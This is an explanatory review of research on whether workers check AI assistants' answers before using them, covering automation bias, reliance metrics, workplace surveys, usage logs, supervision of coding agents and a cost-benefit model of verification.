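# Whether users verify AI answers at work and what prompts them to check

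## The steps between an AI answer and its use

AI assistants use language models to answer questions or produce work on request. People use them in their jobs to look up rules, summarize documents, write code and draft letters. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one, so users have to decide each time whether to check an answer before using it. Checking, or verification, means comparing the answer with at least one other source or testing it, for example by opening the regulation, running the code or asking a colleague. Users who skip the check can face penalties, as in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), where a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had filed citations that an AI system had made up. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews several such cases, including this one.

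The problem predates language models, and psychologists who studied cockpits and control rooms named it automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) defines it in the usual wording as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In a simulated flight task described in Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, students with a computer aid followed its wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of 6, although they knew that the gauges on the same screen were always accurate.

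### From doubt to decision

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies of product search, medical questions, quizzes and similar tasks to learn what happens between reading a wrong answer and acting on it. They focus mainly on assistants that an organization offers in its own name, such as a customer-service chatbot or an employer's knowledge tool. They distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance, which earlier work often did not separate. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. They divide verification into attempting a check and succeeding at it, because a person can check an answer and still miss the error. Reliance is letting the answer determine what one decides or delivers. The four steps are therefore doubt, an attempted check, a successful check, and a decision that takes account of the result.

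People do not always go through the steps in order. Someone short of time may doubt an answer and use it anyway, and someone else may reject an answer on a hunch without finding the mistake.

Users may doubt an answer because of something in it, such as a total that does not match the figures in its column. Blanchard and colleagues call this output-based skepticism. Category-based skepticism comes from knowing that a certain kind of content, such as citations or numerical claims, is more error-prone or carries higher stakes. None of the studies in the review compared one category with another, so it is unclear from this literature whether people look harder at a citation than at a summary.

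The review's main finding is that researchers measure reliance more often than the two steps before it, skepticism and verification. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies, marking all 18 as examining reliance, six as examining verification, two as examining skepticism, and none as examining both skepticism and verification. Even that count overstates how often the earlier steps are measured, because many experimenters aim an intervention at skepticism but record only the final decision. They show a warning, see fewer people accept wrong answers, and infer that the warning made people more skeptical. The study most relevant to work, a field experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, is marked only for reliance.

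Suppose a firm's employees receive 100 wrong answers from their AI assistant. They doubt 40 of them and check 30 of those. The checks expose the error in 18 cases, and the employees correct 17. The other 83 wrong answers end up in the firm's work, so overreliance is 83%. That figure alone doesn't show at which steps the errors got through.

| Step (invented numbers) | Wrong answers that get this far | Lost at this step | What might help |
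|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 40 of 100 | 60 | Knowing where the assistant tends to fail |
| Attempted check | 30 of 40 | 10 | More time, or a source that opens quickly |
| Successful check | 18 of 30 | 12 | A better source, or more skill in reading it |
| Correction | 17 of 18 | 1 | Authority to change the result, or a reason to |

The firm could fix one step completely while the success rates at the other steps stayed the same. If employees checked every answer they doubted, they would correct about 23 errors instead of 17. If every check exposed the error, they would correct about 28. If they doubted every wrong answer, they would correct 42 or 43. Raising doubt would help this firm most, but only because most of its wrong answers go undoubted. In another invented firm, employees doubt 90 of the 100 wrong answers, check 85, find 18 errors and correct 17. Its overreliance is also 83%, but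 making employees more suspicious would achieve almost nothing, because what they need is a better way of checking.

The arithmetic treats the rates as fixed, but they would probably change, since a person who starts to doubt everything may well check a smaller share of it. Blanchard and colleagues see hints that different aids affect different steps. Source citations seem to make it easier to attempt a check, while descriptions of where a model tends to fail helped people detect its errors. The researchers add that nobody has directly tested whether the aids differ in this way.

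### Overreliance and underreliance as rates

Reliance is something a person does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, keep it apart from trust, which is an attitude, because the link between them is loose: people also follow an assistant to save time or reduce their workload. A user can go wrong by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one, and each failure has its own rate:

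overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Appropriate reliance means rarely accepting the assistant's wrong answers (overreliance) and rarely rejecting its correct ones (underreliance). Overreliance is measured as a share of the wrong answers and underreliance as a share of the correct ones, so neither rate can be calculated from how often the user agrees with the assistant or how often the final result is correct. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100 and the user accepts every answer, the user's work is 95% accurate and underreliance is zero, but overreliance is 100% because the user accepted all five wrong answers.

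Researchers have not settled on one measure of reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 8 reported the share of decisions that matched the AI's advice. It also found that 13 reported overreliance, or accepting the AI's advice too readily, but only 8 reported underreliance, or being too cautious about it.

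When a person agrees with a wrong AI answer, agreement alone doesn't show whether the AI misled them or they would have made the same mistake without it. To separate these cases, 20 of the 22 experiments asked participants to answer first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them revise. This design allows two finer measures. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer. When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their answer. The design is less realistic, because people at work often turn to an assistant when they have no answer of their own yet. Raees and Papangelis also count 20 studies with lay participants and 7 with simulated AI.

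Accepting and rejecting are crude categories for what people do with a chatbot's answers, and the clearer rates of each come mostly from short questions with one right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a long answer can be partly right, that a user may keep one paragraph and rewrite the next, and that influence builds up over many turns. They propose measuring, for example, how many of the assistant's words or suggestions a user adopts, or how far the final text departs from the user's own draft. These measures suit real office work better, but they only show how much a person adopted, so someone still has to check whether it was correct.

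### Suspicion and discrimination

Anyone can bring overreliance down to zero by rejecting everything. A useful measure therefore has to separate general suspicion from discrimination, which is how well a user tells right answers from wrong ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, borrowed one from signal detection theory, a branch of the psychology of perception that deals with picking out a signal against noise. Here the wrong answer is the signal, and the measure of discrimination is called d′ ("d-prime"):

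d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A user who rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of zero, no matter how many they reject.

In an invented example, Ana rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. Ben rejects 75% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which gives 0.67 − (−0.84), also about 1.5. The two are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but Ben is more suspicious, so he rejects right answers twice as often. A study that reported only overreliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, would rank him well ahead, at 25% against Ana's 40%.

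Whether an employer should prefer Ana or Ben depends on how often the assistant errs. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, Ana makes 130 mistakes, accepting 40 wrong answers and rejecting 90 right ones, while Ben makes 205. If 500 are wrong, Ana makes 250 and Ben 225. These totals count both kinds of mistake as equally serious, but they rarely are. Rejecting a right answer may waste ten minutes, while accepting a wrong one can lead to a lost lawsuit.

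*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right. Those pooled rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also followed the advice too seldom. The advice in these datasets consisted of labels and probabilities, though. A written answer with reasons and sources may help readers judge it better, or may mislead them more.

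A low d′ also doesn't prove that the user was careless. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the reasons people miss the relevant cue, along with lapses of attention and gaps in training.

### Self-reports, logs and planted errors

What researchers can learn about each step depends on how they collect their evidence. Asking people is the most direct way to learn of a doubt that led to no action, but it works less well for measuring how often they check. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a survey on chatbots, respondents gave an average score of 3.41 to a statement that they often double-check AI answers and 3.12 to a statement that they do not check unless something seems obviously false. Scores near 3 meant neither agreement nor disagreement, so it is hard to derive a rate of checking from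 these answers. Asking people works even less well for finding out whether a check succeeded. For one problem in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), 80.0% of participants were confident that they could prove the solution correct, but only 47.8% of the solutions were correct.

Interaction logs record what people typed, clicked or opened. They don't rely on memory, and they can be very large. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. Of the replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% questioned or disputed it.

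The true verification rate could be higher or lower than that figure. A user who types "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the question goes back to the system that produced the claim. A user who looks the matter up in another tab, finds the answer correct and carries on counts as accepting it. Anyone who took the answer and left the conversation is not counted. Biswas and Lin also warn that their measure does not show whether a check succeeded.

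Click logs come closer to showing whether someone tried to check an answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study of several assistants in which people interacted most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Researchers can't tell from a click alone whether someone read or understood the page. They can also log copying and pasting, as Liu and colleagues did with 77 participants.

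To learn whether users' checks catch errors, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, so they insert mistakes, called planted errors, into AI answers and watch what users do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 members of the public six factual questions each and a chatbot that suggested wrong answers to half of them. Participants were free to look elsewhere. A browser extension logged every page they opened, and the researchers recorded separately whether the final answer matched the chatbot's and whether it was correct. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a similar design that uses both logs and participants' own reports of their sources.

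Combining the methods in this way covers most of the sequence, though researchers still have to rely on what people say to learn whether they doubted an answer. The drawback is that the setting Yazan and colleagues used made checking easier than it is in an ordinary working day, although participants chose freely whether to check. An assistant that is wrong half the time gives people more reason for suspicion than one that errs occasionally, and every question page had a web search button to encourage fact-checking.

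An order to check distorts the results much more. To check spontaneously during a task, a user must first doubt the answer and then decide that checking is worth the effort. An experimenter who tells people to verify each answer supplies the doubt and makes the decision for them. In the first invented firm, where 60% of checks succeed, employees under such an order would find 60 of the 100 errors, compared with 18 when left to themselves. The difference is likely to be large in real life too, because people in cooperative communication seldom consider whether a statement is true unless something prompts them, according to research by Clare and Levine that Blanchard and colleagues cite.

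Telling people to check does not ensure that they do, or that they check well. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system and told them always to double-check its alerts against a built-in drug reference. Each case contained one dangerous prescription. Without any alerts, the students missed it in 49% of cases. When the system failed to flag it and raised a false alarm about a safe drug instead, they missed it in 78%. Some may never have opened the reference, but in earlier experiments, some people viewed all the information they needed and still followed the machine, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

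## How often workers check

In one large survey, two thirds of the employees who use AI at work had at some point used its output without evaluating it. In another, about two thirds of workers said they review AI output every time or most of the time. Both results could be true of the same people, because someone who reviews AI output most of the time may still have skipped the review at some point.

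### What workers report

In a survey of workers in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, 66% said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it (Euronews, 2025). The survey had 32,352 respondents, but Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, specify that the 66% is a share of the employees who use AI at work, not of all employees. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 56% had also made mistakes in their work because of AI. The university's partnership with KPMG funds Lockey's and Gillespie's posts there.

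The second figure comes from Resume Now, a company that sells an AI résumé builder. Its *AI Oversight Gap Report* describes the company's December 2025 poll of 1,012 employed US adults, in which 40% said they review AI output every time before using it and 25% said they do so most of the time. The company's headline is that the other 35% "rarely or only occasionally" review it. That 35% appears to combine the 18% who usually trust the output as it is with the 17% who review it only when something seems off. The label doesn't fit the 17% well, because someone who reviews an answer whenever it looks wrong might do so once a year or several times a day.

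It is also unclear whose habits the poll describes. About 59% of respondents said they had not used AI tools for work, yet 52% said AI plays some role in their typical workweek. If only the 40% who had used AI for work answered the question about reviewing, its percentages are based on about 400 people and have a margin of error of roughly five points. If everyone answered, many were describing what they would do, or what they do outside work.

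The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked about editing instead. They surveyed 1,106 employed US adults from July 10 to 19, 2026, using a panel recruited by sampling postal addresses, which represents the workforce better than a panel that people sign up for. For each of ten common work tasks, such as analyzing data, reading work documents and maintaining records, respondents reported whether they used AI, how much of the task it performed and how much they edited its output.

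Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found that workers used 66% of outputs with minor edits or none, including 6% with no change. They revised 27% more extensively and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. These are shares of tasks as workers remember them, not of individual AI answers, because a worker who analyzes data with AI every day gives one response for all of that work. In most cases, the AI had done only part of the task.

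Other surveys measure attitudes toward human oversight of AI rather than how often workers check its answers. Connext Global, another vendor, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI in their daily work. Human Resources Director's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports that 70% of them defined reliable AI as AI combined with either light human review or dedicated oversight, while 17% thought AI could run on its own with minimal human involvement. People can hold that view and still forward an AI summary they have not read. Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) covers research from Resume Now under a headline that nearly all workers rely on human judgment before turning to technology. That describes where people turn first, and they may still accept an AI answer unchecked.

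In a survey by the technology firm Adaptavist, described in IT Pro's *Two-thirds of workers are so fed up with ‘AI slop’*, 42% of workers said they spent more time verifying AI output than they saved by using it. This suggests that many people check, but it doesn't show how much, because the 42% could include both someone who saves an hour and spends two checking and someone who saves five minutes and spends six. Epoch AI asked about the time taken by individual tasks and found a smaller problem, with roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks taking longer than before, whether because of checking or for some other reason.

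*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey of UK business leaders by the market research company GWI. Of these leaders, 81% use AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. The share who didn't check could be well below 56%, because some may have checked the insight and missed the error. It could also be higher, because the figure excludes leaders who relied on an unchecked insight that didn't prove wrong.

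The most pessimistic claim comes from Cawley (2026), who reported in late October, in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, that "barely any workers" verify the information AI gives them. The surveys above don't support a figure that low. Even in the poll by Resume Now, which presents its results as evidence of too little oversight, 65% of respondents said they review AI output at least most of the time.

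### Why the figures differ

The Melbourne researchers asked whether workers had ever used an AI answer without checking it, and people who use AI every day have many chances to do so at least once. If every worker had a 1% chance of skipping the check on each answer, about 66% would have used at least one unchecked answer after 108 answers (1 − 0.99^108 ≈ 0.66). The survey would also find 66% if that share of workers never checked anything and the other 34% checked everything. Workers check 99% of answers in the first case and 34% in the second.

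Resume Now asked about habits, and 60% of its respondents do not review AI output every time, so they have presumably used some of it unreviewed. That is close to the Melbourne survey's 66%, even though one result sounds alarming and the other fairly reassuring. Some of the similarity may be coincidence, because the Melbourne sample spans 47 countries, and AI use at work is much more common in the emerging economies among them (72% of employees) than in the advanced ones (49%).

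Epoch AI's figure is also 66%, but the match is a coincidence because editing and checking are separate activities. An analyst who recalculates every total in a table and finds them all correct has checked the table without editing it, while a colleague who rewrites only the introduction to fit the company's style has edited without checking. If an assistant is right nine times in ten, workers who checked all its output would still use about 90% of it with few or no changes. Workers who checked none of it, but rewrote a third for style, would use about 67% that way.

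The table shows how far each result narrows the possible checking rate. This assumes that respondents answered accurately and that they all use AI equally often. For Resume Now, it also assumes that "most of the time" means more than half the time and that "usually trust" means reviewing less than half the time.

| Survey | What the headline figure counts | Result | Share of answers checked that would fit |
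|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne Business School | Workers who have ever used AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 34% to almost 100% |
| Resume Now | Workers who review AI output every time | 40% | About 53% to 91% |
| Epoch AI | Outputs used unchanged or with minor edits | 66% | 0% to 100% |

Only the Resume Now poll narrows the range much, and it has the weakest sample of the three. The assumption that workers use AI equally is also doubtful. If the people who use AI most are the ones who have stopped reviewing its answers, the share of answers that workers check could be far below 53%.

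Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as reviewing or evaluating. Many probably count reading the text through, which can raise a doubt but doesn't verify the answer, so the surveys probably overstate how often workers check. Some of the UK business leaders Woollacott describes use one AI to fact-check another's output, and they may well count this as verification.

Even a worker with a clear definition of evaluating a draft may not know when a check is complete. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes an argument by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Feigh argues that people usually know when something they are creating is finished, but someone checking an AI draft has no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what form it might take.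 Two people who spend the same ten minutes on a draft could answer differently when asked whether they had evaluated it.

Respondents may also overstate how often they check because they want to look careful. Melbourne Business School found that 47% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen other employees do so. This gap may hint that people are franker about their colleagues than about themselves, although several people can also witness the same careless colleague.

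Lockey and Gillespie report that 61% of workers had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey by the software vendor WalkMe in which employees had largely stopped faking AI expertise. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, suggests that the change reflects unearned confidence rather than progress. If he is right, a second source of error in self-reports may be growing, because an overconfident worker can sincerely report a quick glance as a review.

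### Checks recorded in use

Usage logs are the alternative to self-reports, but employers often don't have them because the companies that run the assistants hold most of the records. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and 42% used tools their employer provided.

Anthropic analyzed 9,830 conversations with its assistant Claude from a single week in January 2026. The sample covers Claude.ai users in general, not only people at work. An automated tool recorded whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviors, including checking facts, pointing out missing context and asking the model to explain its reasoning.

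Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found less visible checking in the 1,209 conversations (12.3%) where Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, program or interactive tool. Users in those conversations were 3.7 percentage points less likely than other users to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. However, they gave Claude more direction. They were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format.

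The drop is small but unexpected. Across the same data, users who refined their work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who did not, probably partly because longer conversations give any behavior more chances to appear. Refinement was 9.7 points more common in artifact conversations than in others, so one would expect more questioning in them.

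Anthropic suggests that a polished result may seem to need no further questions. The tasks may also demand less factual precision, since a user who wants a screen layout has few facts to check. Or users may check the work where Anthropic can't see it, by running a program or showing a draft to a colleague. This last explanation is quite plausible for code, because running a program is the obvious way to test it. The data can't show which explanation is right, because people who asked for artifacts were doing different tasks from people who didn't.

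Anthropic's sample probably also leaves out much of the least careful use. It contains only conversations with several exchanges, so it misses anyone who asked one question, copied the answer and left. Its figures can't be compared directly with Biswas and Lin's, because Anthropic counted whole conversations and they counted individual replies.

#### Supervising agents

Checking works differently with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions themselves. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it asks for permission before each of these actions, but users can have them approved automatically. Anthropic can therefore see some of this supervision in its records, including who approves each step, who lets the agent run and who interrupts it.

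Anthropic's study of these records, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, found that as people gain experience, they use full automatic approval more but also interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. The interruption rate was 5% for users with around 10 sessions and about 9% for experienced users, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarizes the study.

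Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when something seems unusual. If so, they have replaced a check that the software requires at every step with checks at moments they choose. This may be a better use of their attention, provided they notice when a check is needed.

These patterns may have other explanations. Users sometimes interrupt an agent to add a requirement they forgot, not because they doubt its work. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. According to the Greek Courier's text of the study, manual approval is the default setting, so part of the shift may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

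People who approve each action by hand don't necessarily check it either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so the clicks can add up quickly.

Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. This figure doesn't show whether they look at requests before approving them, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. If 5 requests in 100 were harmful and a user refused 7, those refusals could include all 5 harmful requests or none of them. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know which requests were harmful, just as they need planted errors to learn whether people catch wrong answers.

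A developer who approves an agent's actions automatically can still check the work at the end by reading the changes and testing the program. The wait is usually short. The median turn, in which the agent works before handing control back, lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

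### Failures that became public

Sometimes another person checks an AI answer and finds it wrong after the user has relied on it. Most of the known examples come from courts. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases involving material that AI systems made up, typically citations like those that led to the sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*. It held 1,434 cases in May 2026.

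Lockey and Gillespie recount that in October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologized after an A$440,000 report it had prepared for the federal government turned out to contain multiple AI-generated errors. Several people normally handle a report of that size before it reaches the client, so more than one person probably missed the errors.

Such cases prove that professionals sometimes skip or fail a check when a great deal depends on it. They can't show how often this happens, because the number of public failures depends on several things at once:

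public failures = AI answers used × share that are wrong × share of wrong answers the user misses × share of missed errors that someone later exposes

The database counts 1,434 cases but not the total number of filings in which lawyers used AI. If lawyers had used AI in 100,000 filings, those cases would be about 1.4% of them, and if they had used it in 10 million, about 0.014%. The count also excludes lawyers who found an invented citation and deleted it before filing.

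For the same reason, a rising count doesn't prove that lawyers have become less careful. They may be using AI more, or judges and opponents may be looking harder for invented citations. A falling count could mean that the models make fewer errors while lawyers check as little as before.

AI errors in court filings are unusually likely to be caught. A citation is easy to look up, the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check it, and the judge's decision often puts the error on the public record. A wrong market estimate in an internal memo meets none of these conditions. A difference in the number of known failures between law and marketing would therefore reflect how often errors are caught more than how often workers check AI answers.

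Errors that stay inside an organization sometimes surface when a colleague has to deal with them. Researchers from BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab asked US workers about "workslop", AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. Lockey and Gillespie report that 40% had received some from their peers in the past month, and that each instance took almost two hours to resolve. This survey does have a known denominator, but it counts recipients rather than senders. One sender can reach a whole department, so the 40% could have received it from a much smaller share of workers who passed on work without checking it.

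## What leads a person to check or not

A worker who passes on a flawed AI draft saves the few minutes a check would have taken, and a colleague may then lose almost two hours putting it right. The decision to check therefore depends partly on costs and benefits, and on who bears them. In its simplest form, a check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss that finding it would avoid, and c is the cost of checking.

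### The value of a check

Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a check finds 60% of the errors, and each error that gets through takes 120 minutes to fix. A check then saves 0.10 × 0.6 × 120 = 7.2 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less time than that. If the assistant's error rate falls to 2%, the same check saves only 1.4 minutes. Looking up a clause in a regulation often takes longer, so a user who skips that check isn't necessarily careless.

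The result also depends on whose lost time is counted. If the worker loses only 20 of the 120 minutes and colleagues or clients lose the rest, the check saves the worker 1.2 minutes on average instead of 7.2. A five-minute check would then save the organization time overall but leave the worker worse off.

The formula leaves out several things, including that people can choose how thoroughly to check. With p and L as in the first example, a one-minute look that finds 30% of errors saves 3.6 minutes, while a ten-minute check that finds 80% saves 9.6, so only the quick look saves more time than it takes.

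It also leaves out false alarms, in which a check persuades someone to reject a right answer. Suppose this happens with 5% of right answers and wastes 20 minutes each time. When the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, false alarms waste an average of about one minute per check, and the value of checking falls from 1.4 minutes to less than half a minute.

The formula also leaves out what people learn from a check. Someone new to an assistant can use early checks to find out how often it errs, so those checks are worth more than the time they save that day. Averages can also be a poor guide when the worst outcome is severe. A lawyer who could face sanctions may reasonably check citations even if the expected loss in minutes is small.

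The largest omission is that users don't know p, d or L and have to guess them. In the first example, suppose the assistant is wrong 10% of the time but the user believes it is wrong only 5% of the time. The user would expect a check to save 3.6 minutes and would skip one that takes five, even though it would save more time on average than it takes. A user who never doubts the answer doesn't make this comparison at all.

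### Costs and stakes in a maze experiment

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar account on members of the public. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer had to solve the maze to check it, which takes much longer on a 50-by-50 grid than on a 10-by-10 one. Others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. They could check the answer by following the path, because it ran through a wall when the AI was wrong.

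Most results went in the direction the formula suggests. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no difference in easy ones, where checking took little effort anyway. When the researchers gave the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which takes more effort to follow, people accepted more wrong answers than when it was highlighted. In another study, with 114 participants, overreliance fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

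Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the highlighted path would also help in medium mazes, but it made no clear difference. They suggest that those mazes may not have been hard enough. That could be true, but without a separate measure of effort, a cost-benefit account can explain almost any result afterwards by adjusting the assumed effort.

The experiments support the idea that people respond to how much effort checking takes and to what they stand to gain. They provide little evidence on how people respond to the AI's error rate, because the researchers kept it at one in five. Participants had also practiced with the AI and received feedback on every answer, so they had a fair idea of how often it erred, which people at work seldom have.

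### Attention when errors are rare

Checking is less useful when an assistant makes fewer errors, so it makes sense to check a better assistant less often. But people may also check less well when errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes research showing that people who monitor for rare signals miss a larger share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch goes on longer.

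Checking less doesn't necessarily mean more errors in the finished work. In the first example, a user who checks every answer finds 60% of the errors, so 4 wrong answers in 100 get through. A user who checks nothing from the better assistant lets through only 2. The result reverses if the user's checks are very good. For example, a user who catches every error when checking would let none through with the weaker assistant, and would let more through by checking less with the better one.

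In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a model on that assumption, in which a person who makes the effort always decides correctly. The model predicts that better AI can lead to worse decisions. To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters, who each screened 44 applications for a software job. They had to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that included test scores, so he knew the right answers.

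He randomly assigned each recruiter an almost perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and had practiced with it before the 32 applications that counted.

Recruiters paid less attention with the more accurate AI than with the less accurate one. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those whose AI was 75% accurate spent about 10 seconds more, while those whose AI was 85% accurate spent roughly as long as those without AI. Recruiters followed the 85% AI's recommendation about 74% of the time and the 75% AI's about 53%.

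The evidence that recruiters made worse decisions with the better AI is much weaker. About 74% of their interview decisions were correct with the better AI and 75% with the weaker one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on a ten-point measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, and that result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

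Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Taken at face value, the averages imply that in 100 applications they overruled about 8 of the AI's 15 wrong recommendations and about 18 of its 85 right ones. More checking of the same quality would have made their results worse, because they overruled more right recommendations than wrong ones. But the recruiters had only the application to judge by. An employee who can look up the regulation behind an AI answer has a better chance of telling whether it is right.

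Collins also notes that the two AIs came with different descriptions. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". The more favorable description may have made recruiters less careful, as much as the accuracy figure did. The AIs had error rates of 15% and 25%, so mistakes were not rare with either.

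A small experiment suggests that people's attention can fade after a single good result from an AI agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an agent on tasks that sometimes contained silent defects, which gave no visible sign of failure. They resolved 12 of 24 defects when the defective task came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correctly completed task came between the failure and the defective task. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and with so few cases the true gap could be much smaller.

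If the pattern is real, people react too strongly to the latest result. Someone who has seen 2 errors in 20 answers has reason to expect an error rate of about 10%. One more correct answer lowers the rate to 2 in 21, or about 9.5%, which should hardly change how closely they check the next answer.

### The reasons workers give

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The respondents described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported thinking critically in 555 of them (59%). Critical thinking here includes checking, but also setting a goal, rewriting a prompt and adjusting the tone of a draft. In their written answers, 114 people described comparing the output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 described examining the sources the AI had cited.

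People who were more confident that the AI could do the task were less likely to report critical thinking. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with about half the odds of reporting it, equivalent to a drop from the average chance of 59% to about 42%. People who were more confident in their own abilities were more likely to report critical thinking. The odds were about 30% higher for each point of confidence in doing the task without AI, and about 36% higher for each point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output.

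These results fit the formula fairly well, because people confident in the AI expect few errors and those who know the subject expect to find errors quickly. But Lee and colleagues stress that their survey can't establish causes. The link may also run the other way, since a worker who examines an answer closely and finds mistakes will probably rate the AI lower afterwards. The respondents were also fairly young, and some seem to have confused less effort with less critical thinking.

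The survey also asked people why they thought critically. The most common reason was to avoid harm, which 116 people mentioned. One pharmacist double-checked documents written with ChatGPT because a mistake could have led to suspension. Another 74 people wanted to improve the quality of their work. A further 13 wanted to develop their skills, for example by understanding code well enough to write it unaided next time, a benefit the formula leaves out.

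Most of the obstacles correspond to a term in the formula, although the match is approximate.

| Obstacle to critical thinking | People who mentioned it (of 319) | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting or relying on the AI for the task | 83 | Low expected p |
| Not knowing how to improve the answer | 72 | Finding an error avoids little loss |
| Difficulty inspecting the answer, for example from lack of knowledge | 58 | Low d or high c |
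| Seeing the task as trivial | 55 | Low L |
| Lack of time | 44 | High c |
| Using the output only as a secondary aid | 14 | Low L |
| Seeing critical thinking as outside the job | 11 | Someone else bears L |

People named these obstacles in their own words, so others may have faced them without mentioning them. The second row covers workers who doubt an answer and find the fault but still use it, because the assistant keeps repeating its mistake or they can't write anything better. Making checks easier wouldn't help them much.

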